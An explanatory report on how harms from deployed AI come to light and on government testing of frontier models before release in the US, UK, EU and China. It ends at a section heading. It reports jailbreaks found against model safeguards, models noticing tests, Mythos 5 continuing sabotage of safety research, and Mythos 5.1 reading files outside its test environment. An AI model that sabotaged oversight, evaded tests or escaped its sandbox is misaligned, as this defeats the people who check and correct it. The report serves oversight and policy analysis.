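# How harms from deployed AI systems come to light: review before release and investigation after it

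## How a harm becomes publicly known: steps and terms

Deployed AI systems sometimes cause harm. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a hiring tool marks down older applicants, or a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. The public may not learn of such a harm for years. The company that built the system may hold the only records, the injured person may not know that an AI system was involved, and a regulator may learn of the case but keep it confidential.

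In a pre-release review, a government or other outside body examines an AI model before the company offers it to the public. A post-release investigation is any official or private inquiry into what an AI system did once people had begun to use it, including a regulator's case or a newspaper's reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to ask for safety testing before a release, or for reports when a model does serious harm within their borders, and note that the companies have much of the relevant expertise.

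Review before release can't catch every harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, gives several reasons. Most pre-release tests run in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different tries. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests.

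### Harms, hazards and incidents

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines harm as injury to people's physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Damage to property includes financial loss. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to such a harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

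Definitions differ most on near misses. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat a near miss as an incident that happened to do no damage, and reserve "hazard" for a flaw in the system. Their terms can be pictured as a sequence. If a driverless car's software misreads stop signs that have stickers on them, that flaw is a hazard. When the car is on a street with such a sign, the hazard becomes what Wei and Heim call a situation. If the car then runs the sign and misses a cyclist by a metre, that is a near miss, and if it hits the cyclist, that is a harm event.

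In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare current definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents, includes near harms and alleged ones, while recent laws mostly define narrower classes of event. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of whether one fault in one model that hurts a thousand people is one incident or a thousand. Any count of AI incidents depends on the answer chosen, which is usually unstated.

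A developer is a company that builds and trains a model, and a deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own service or decisions, as an employer does when it buys software to rank applicants. One company can be both, and a model can pass through several companies between its developer and the person it affects.

### From the harm to a public finding

Five things must happen before the public has a verified account of a harm. Someone must notice the harm, link it to an AI system, have a reason or a duty to report it, and reach a body able to verify it. Someone must then publish the finding.

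Noticing a harm can be hard, and automated monitoring misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though these were faults in running services, which engineers watch closely. The developer and deployer may both miss a harm that is spread thinly over many people, in which case it comes to light only if someone affected speaks up.

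Linking the harm to an AI system is harder still when the people affected can't see the system at work. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports a man's claim that software from Workday, a maker of hiring tools, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. An applicant normally sees only the rejection. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim, and to belong to the group each must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replied in filings of 10 November 2026 that there is no evidence its AI did so. Workday adds that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer switches them on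 and configures them. If so, whether the AI processed a given application depends on the employer's settings. The case dates from 2023, and the parties still dispute the link between the software and the rejections.

A person or company that has made the link still needs a reason to tell anyone. The law requires only some companies to report, and only for some events. Where no such duty applies, they may have a reason to stay silent. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary scheme for reporting to a regulator would fail if fear of fines deterred reporting.

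A newspaper can verify that a person died and print the messages that the family found, but verifying why the model answered as it did requires access to the system. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), developers have complete documentation of their systems and the access needed to diagnose a fault, while the main public databases rely on news articles. Even a verified finding may not be shared outside the body that made it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the European Union's reporting rules nor the Californian and New York laws require public disclosure of the reports.

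Mengesha and colleagues draw a similar funnel for how a harm ends up in a public database. It includes an easily forgotten stage in which someone has to create a record of the harm and the record has to survive. The steps do not always come in the same order. An academic survey may reveal a pattern before any of the people affected has noticed it, and a lawsuit may establish the link to an AI system long after newspapers have reported the harm.

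### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI systems of some kind cause 1,000 harms in a year. People notice half of them, which leaves 500. They link a fifth of those to the system, which leaves 100. They report a tenth of those, which leaves 10, and some competent body verifies half of the reports and publishes what it found. The public learns of 5:

1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 5

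No single rate is absurdly low, but multiplying them brings the count down to 5. In this example, better reporting could raise the count more than better verification. Perfect verification would raise it to 10, whereas it would reach 50 if everyone who had made the link also reported it.

To estimate the true number of harms from the public record, a reader has to divide the 5 known harms by the product of the four rates, which works only if somebody has measured those rates. If each rate could be as low as half or as high as twice the assumed value, the same 5 known harms would be consistent with any true number from about 63 to 16,000.

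Trends in the count are also an unreliable guide to trends in harm. If press interest raises the share reported from a tenth to three tenths, the count triples from 5 to 15 even though the amount of harm is unchanged. If harms double to 2,000 while the share linked to the system falls from a fifth to a tenth, the count stays at 5.

Some fields do have a measured reporting rate. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by Dolbeer of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, 910 reports point to about 1,000 collisions, so the total is not uncertain by orders of magnitude. Reaching that rate took many overlapping channels, with at least ten other systems contributing reports besides the central one.

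AI as a whole has nothing comparable. The OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in reputable news outlets, according to Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, cautions that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that act on their own, states that its counts depend on who publishes and do not estimate how often failures happen. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site. A company with a good disclosure programme can therefore look worse than one that does not disclose its failures.

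### Crashes, scores and conversations

The rates also differ by type of harm, so the public record is a skewed sample as well as a small one.

A crash is easy to notice because it has a time, a place, a victim and often a police report. If the car had no driver, it is also obvious that software was involved. Mengesha and colleagues put a fatal collision that a regulator investigates among the events most likely to enter a database.

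Bias in hiring scores is visible only in aggregate. Suppose a tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones (invented figures). No single rejection looks wrong, because most applicants in both groups are rejected. Seeing the pattern requires comparing thousands of outcomes by age, and normally only the employer or its software supplier can do that. Neither gains by looking. New York City has tried to force such comparisons. According to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, guidance from the city's consumer and worker protection department, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, has made information about the audit public, and has given candidates the required notices. The notices help applicants link a rejection to the tool by telling them that one is being used.

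The public record is distorted when some harms come to light more often than others. Suppose 90% of 100 crashes come to light, but only 0.05% of 10,000 unfair rejections. The public then knows of 90 crashes and 5 rejections, and might reasonably conclude that crashes are AI's main problem.

Harms in private conversations are also hidden, because often only the user and the company have a copy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that public records over-represent acute and legally visible events. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or slow persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. In all 1,331 cases, the account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from the child.

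Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 with US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared this with the AI Incident Database, which held two matching entries for that year. Both entries were individual suicides rather than conversations, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a reporting rate. Still, very little of this behaviour left a public trace.

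The estimate is shaky because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. One of those figures is that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Without this voluntary disclosure, the estimate would have had little basis. For 2025, the database entries rose to 12, only six of which were individual cases, and the estimate of harmful conversations rose to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought such support tripled over the same period, from about 4 million to 12 million. If these numbers are roughly right, chatbots responded badly in a smaller share of these conversations but a larger number of them, and the incident count alone doesn't show either change.

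### The routes

| Route | Who starts it | Stage | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A government body, often by agreement with the developer | Before release | The testers and the developer; the public sees what they publish |
| Company monitoring | The developer or deployer | After release | The company |
| Complaints and press reports | Users, families, employees, reporters | After release | Whoever receives the complaint; everyone, once a story runs |
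| Mandatory incident reports | A company under a legal duty | After release | The authority that receives them, often not the public |
| Lawsuits | Injured people or state attorneys general | After release | The parties and the court; the public sees open filings |
| Official investigations | A regulator or other public body | Mostly after release | The investigators; the public, if they publish |

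Each route is strong at some steps and weak at others. A company that monitors its own system is well placed to notice a harm but has little reason to publish it. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but it starts only after somebody has noticed a harm and suspects its source. Government testing before release mostly finds hazards rather than harms, because the public has not yet used the model.

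### What investigators ask to see

Disputes over access often concern four kinds of material. A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training data is the text, images or past decisions the model learned from. Logs record what users typed, what the system answered and when, and which other programs it operated. Internal documents include test results, risk assessments, emails and records of who approved a release.

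Sidhu and colleagues explain that logs can show how a system's behaviour departed from what its makers intended, while organisational records can show whether a decision or a gap in procedure contributed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the car misidentified a stop sign. Without that context, a database could file both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause. Training data can matter as much. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

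Commercial secrecy and privacy are both obstacles to obtaining this material. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without the user's consent, and that the company's promises to business customers may also block sharing.

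## Government testing before release

Testing a model before release avoids the privacy problem, because the public has not yet typed anything into it. Testing can still expose the developer's commercial secrets, and governments handle this risk differently. American and British testers examine unreleased models by agreement with the developer. The European Union mostly asks for documents, while China requires a security assessment before a public launch.

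### How a test works

The American testing body is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

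A test begins with an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding, in which the centre and the developer set out what each intends to do. No federal law requires a developer to sign one.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often in more than one version. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, for example, they can't tell whether it could have carried one out. They can also test a version with the safeguards on to see how hard they are to get round.

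A model tested early may gain abilities from later training. At a White House briefing in August 2026, companies were encouraged to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testing late shows more accurately what will be released but leaves the developer less time to fix problems before launch.

The testers next give the model tasks chosen to test for particular risks. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes asked the models sets of questions, gave them tasks to carry out with software tools, and had experts probe them by hand. The subjects included biology, hacking and software development.

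The risks chosen for testing limit which harms the tests can reveal. NIST describes the American tests as measuring capabilities and risks related to national security. Such tests aren't designed to catch a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, or a chatbot that slowly deepens a user's dependence on it. Most harms people complain about after release are outside the tests' scope.

Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret material to judge a model's answers. According to NIST, the results mainly help developers make voluntary improvements to their products and give officials a clear understanding of what the models can do.

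A developer that receives a worrying result can repair the model, strengthen its safeguards, restrict the first users, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. CAISI can't stop the release, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Other parts of the government do have powers they can use against a model, and they used them against Anthropic's in June 2026.

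### From two agreements to five

The centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to a spokesperson cited in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the two older agreements remained in force in updated form. The centre had renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

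NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include assessments made after release, since NIST's wording covers both kinds. The announcement doesn't name the models or give any results, so outsiders can't work out what share of the year's major releases the centre examined or how often it found something serious.

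Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The company at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could look for security weaknesses. The model led to the next change in government testing, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to set up a new review process.

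The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tasks for scoring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the benchmark and set a threshold score. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", a designation the director of the NSA makes after consulting other officials.

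A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. Public release comes later, and the order does not specify how much later.

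The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as running up to the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November (invented dates), government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. Because 30 days is a maximum, the developer could also hand the model over on 28 September and still be within the terms.

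Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models.

Commerce, NIST's parent department, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The overlap may be smaller in practice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the new framework is expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

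The arrangement is also narrower in subject than the centre's agreements, which cover national security in general, because the benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was dangerously helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold, though CAISI could still test it under the older agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside body with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch an error. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities where they could check the benchmark without making it public. This would require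 extra time and staff in a process meant to take no more than a month.

### The case for a voluntary and classified process

In the order, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to talent, innovation and a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. He also accepts that advanced models raise national security questions that agencies need to handle together. A voluntary scheme is meant to satisfy both concerns. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. An earlier draft would have had developers submit models 90 days before release. The order cut this to 30 days, a large concession to companies that release new models every few months.

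There is also a legal reason for making the process voluntary. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing scheme without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The order invokes no such authority. The president could therefore start a voluntary process without waiting for Congress.

Secrecy can help keep attackers from using a detailed benchmark for hacking ability to evaluate or improve their own systems (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers also have more reason to hand over an unreleased model if the government promises to protect it, and the order requires safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property.

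These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to withhold the rules of the process, such as who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens to the results. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework. When Axios asked about this for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official refused without making a security argument, replying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

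### Why critics call it licensing

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's newest public model. The public lost access to both. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

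Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the result as a licensing system in all but name. He makes this argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and he returned to the subject on the legal site Lawfare in October. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that the combined steps mean the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early and influences when the public may have it. The export controls work as an implicit threat to every other developer, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its main product will probably agree to a "voluntary" request.

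The charge also comes from people who don't oppose the administration. On the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the testing programme as a de facto preapproval regime. Its author had predicted that outcome when Trump signed the order.

The argument's account of what happened is well supported. OpenAI stated publicly that it limited the launch because the government had asked, and that it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. It might have agreed to a twelve-day delay even if the government had not acted against Anthropic's models, since refusing a security request from the White House carries risks. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that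 there were no published criteria, no required disclosure and no route of appeal, and he wants Congress to supply them.

The Fable case is also an odd example of review before release, because the government acted after the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the technical details. But in Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's evaluations had little influence.

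The legal basis is also doubtful. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, these rules fit a chatbot poorly, because a user has only potential access to answers the model hasn't yet produced, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department also couldn't easily have listed the models as controlled items, because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights in May 2025.

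A normal licensing system would at least leave a record, because the authority publishes its criteria and usually gives a refused applicant reasons that a court can examine. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, developers now face suspension "under criteria the public has never seen". Fable's users learned that officials considered it dangerous, but they had no official test result to help them judge the danger themselves.

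### Who learns the results

The centre published some of its findings until June 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. The centre was to continue testing internally and could still work with other agencies.

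Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the administration to reverse the decision. In his letter of 30 June, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he noted that the centre had published research on serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He argued that publishing such work can help businesses avoid unsafe products and lets other researchers build on the government's methods. The DeepSeek research involves no American company's secrets, and the centre needs no confidentiality agreement to test open models that anyone can download. A general halt to reports stops those findings too.

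The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. They finished the framework on schedule at the start of August, but the centre was still not publishing reports in November. Implementing the order can take longer than writing the framework, and the administration has given no public date for the reports to resume.

The framework is also unpublished. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, but gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. On 4 August officials briefed a selected group of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*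 (2026) reports that those companies agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still don't know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Small developers that weren't briefed have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms.

In mid-October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect British testers, who examine American models before release and whose findings have reached the public through the developers' own documents.

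Access to test information is very uneven. The testers, the agencies they work with and the model's developer know the results. Other developers and researchers may see the classified assessments only "as appropriate", and the government decides what is appropriate. The public depends on the system card, where the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards in as much detail as it chooses. If a flaw later injures someone, the government may already have known about it without anyone outside knowing that it did.

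### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISI has a small budget for this work. It is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A bill in Congress would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law for the first time, so that an administration could no longer drop them at will.

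It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, a decision attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

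In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions. Critics fear that political appointees or a friendly industry could get findings altered or muted. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The critics' fear is hard to check because public reports have stopped, so outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the government later announced.

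The report contrasts this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. Someone choosing a chatbot can't look up the government's assessment of it.

The administration is meanwhile relying on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September, Trump and a group of technology executives agreed to a voluntary accord that includes independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The accord had no dates until early December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for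 technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies will choose and hire their own auditors.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Like CAISSI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to block a model and relies on developers' cooperation. But it has almost six times the funding, by Transformer's comparison, and more than three times the staff. Transformer and the Associated Press base their funding ratios on different American totals, but both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

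AISI also has better connections within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the American centre found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British testers have been more skilled. The difference is suggestive, but a system card includes only what the developer chooses to publish and the testers allow, so the American centre may have found vulnerabilities that were never published.

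The European Union relies mainly on documentation. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers that follow the code's transparency chapter complete a standard form for each model, covering the model's architecture, size, training method, data sources, and the computing power and energy used in training. They keep the form up to date and give it to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, on request.

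The code has further provisions for models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model sends the AI Office a safety report, normally before the model goes on the market. The report has to describe the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

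Unlike CAISI, the EU regulator therefore receives a written account that the developer produces under a law backed by fines. But the AI Office does not have to run its own tests before a launch, and it does not issue an approval. A developer could describe its tests accurately even if they missed an important flaw. The public sees less than the regulator does, because the code asks developers to publish a summary only as far as one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

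China makes testing before release compulsory, which the American order expressly does not do. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that are open to the public and able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits most chatbots. The company tests its own model first. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on a separate set of questions that the model should refuse. The company then files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests before registering the service.

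The assessment covers discrimination and privacy violations as well as political content, so it includes some everyday harms that the American tests leave out. It also enforces censorship. The standard's first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model can fail for answering a political question truthfully. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, so the public can learn that a chatbot passed, but not how it did on the questions about discrimination or what the company changed so that it would pass.

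Some American opponents of government review fear a drift in the same direction. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a White House that vets models before launch can hold up a developer's revenue, and so can extract concessions in return for approval. The demands might start with safety and later extend to speech. No public record shows that this happened with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI and the government have not published the terms on which the administration cleared it.

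## What testing before release finds and what it misses

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the American centre's own account of what it found at the two companies, is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The companies have more reason to describe flaws they fixed quickly than flaws they did not.

### Flaws found in 2025

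In July 2025 CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser and other software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers used early access to learn the system's design, then attacked the product after its release. They found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first judged the flaws useless to an attacker, then worked out an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

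The testers used early access to prepare, but they attacked the product when the public was already using it. So one of the best-documented American findings isn't strictly a result of testing before release.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policies. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

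AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement, and the training of its classifiers (programs that flag forbidden content). By the end, AISI judged that anyone developing an attack that beat all the safeguards would need sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings, probably enough to get banned before succeeding. OpenAI doesn't date the individual fixes, so readers can't tell how many flaws remained open on the two launch days.

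CAISI and AISI also tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers received models with every level of protection from none to full, along with design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. They found several ways past the classifiers, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched some of these. In one case it redesigned the safeguard, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and not similar ones. It was still working on one recent finding when it published the account.

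### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, quotes AISI's conclusions. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

AISI had early versions of Mythos attack three simulated computer networks. Mythos completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network, which no model has beaten, it got as far as step 21 of 23. AISI concluded that the model can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside them. Anthropic can't patch this ability like a software bug, because the same skill makes the model useful to defenders. Anthropic can only control who can use the ability, which is the purpose of Fable's safeguards.

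AISI tested the final launch version of those safeguards. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI described the results as interim, from "a compressed testing window", and was still testing when Anthropic released Fable. Anthropic said it would keep working on the safeguards.

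Other testers had far less success. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts, over roughly 1,000 hours, to break very similar safeguards on an older Claude model. They found no universal jailbreak (one that works across most forbidden requests) and only two that worked on a single task. The contest was harder than a real attack would be, because contestants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Its results alone would have made the safeguards look nearly unbreakable.

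OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, also shows how much the result depends on the tester. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after fixes. Four private organisations tested for over a month from 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks with no apparent loss of skill. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

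AISI had help that a criminal wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. An attack that took AISI hours might take an outsider much longer, though an outsider wouldn't have to finish before launch.

The trade publication Forkast noticed that the US government had responded inconsistently. Officials cut off access to Fable because of jailbreaks, then allowed the broad release of GPT-5.6, although AISI's findings suggested that GPT-5.6's jailbreaks might be more severe. That ranking is less certain, because AISI had warned that the time it took to break Fable's safeguards was not comparable with its tests of other models. It had to adapt its methods during the work.

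AISI also checked whether the models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed case of either model starting sabotage unprompted. In a second test, AISI gave models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos 5 actively continued it in 14% of cases, compared with 1% or 2% for earlier Claude models and about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's new family. AISI called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use, where a model might never be given such a record.

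The institute didn't get to examine Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, before its release in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that only selected American organisations could use the model at first. A later review could still find flaws, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Another outside partner tested Mythos 5.1 and saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

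### Subjects outside the tests

UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies strengthen the security of their systems. Its published findings fit those purposes, covering hacking, biological misuse and models that undermine their overseers. Neither 2026 card reports a government test of whether a model encourages a suicidal user or confirms a delusion. The companies ran the mental-health tests themselves.

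The British government renamed the institute and narrowed its remit in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". His main examples were bias, discrimination and privacy.

The narrow scope of government testing is defensible because governments employ weapons and intelligence specialists whom companies can't easily hire, and because a biological attack carried out with a model's help could kill many people before anyone could withdraw the model.

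### Failures too rare to show up

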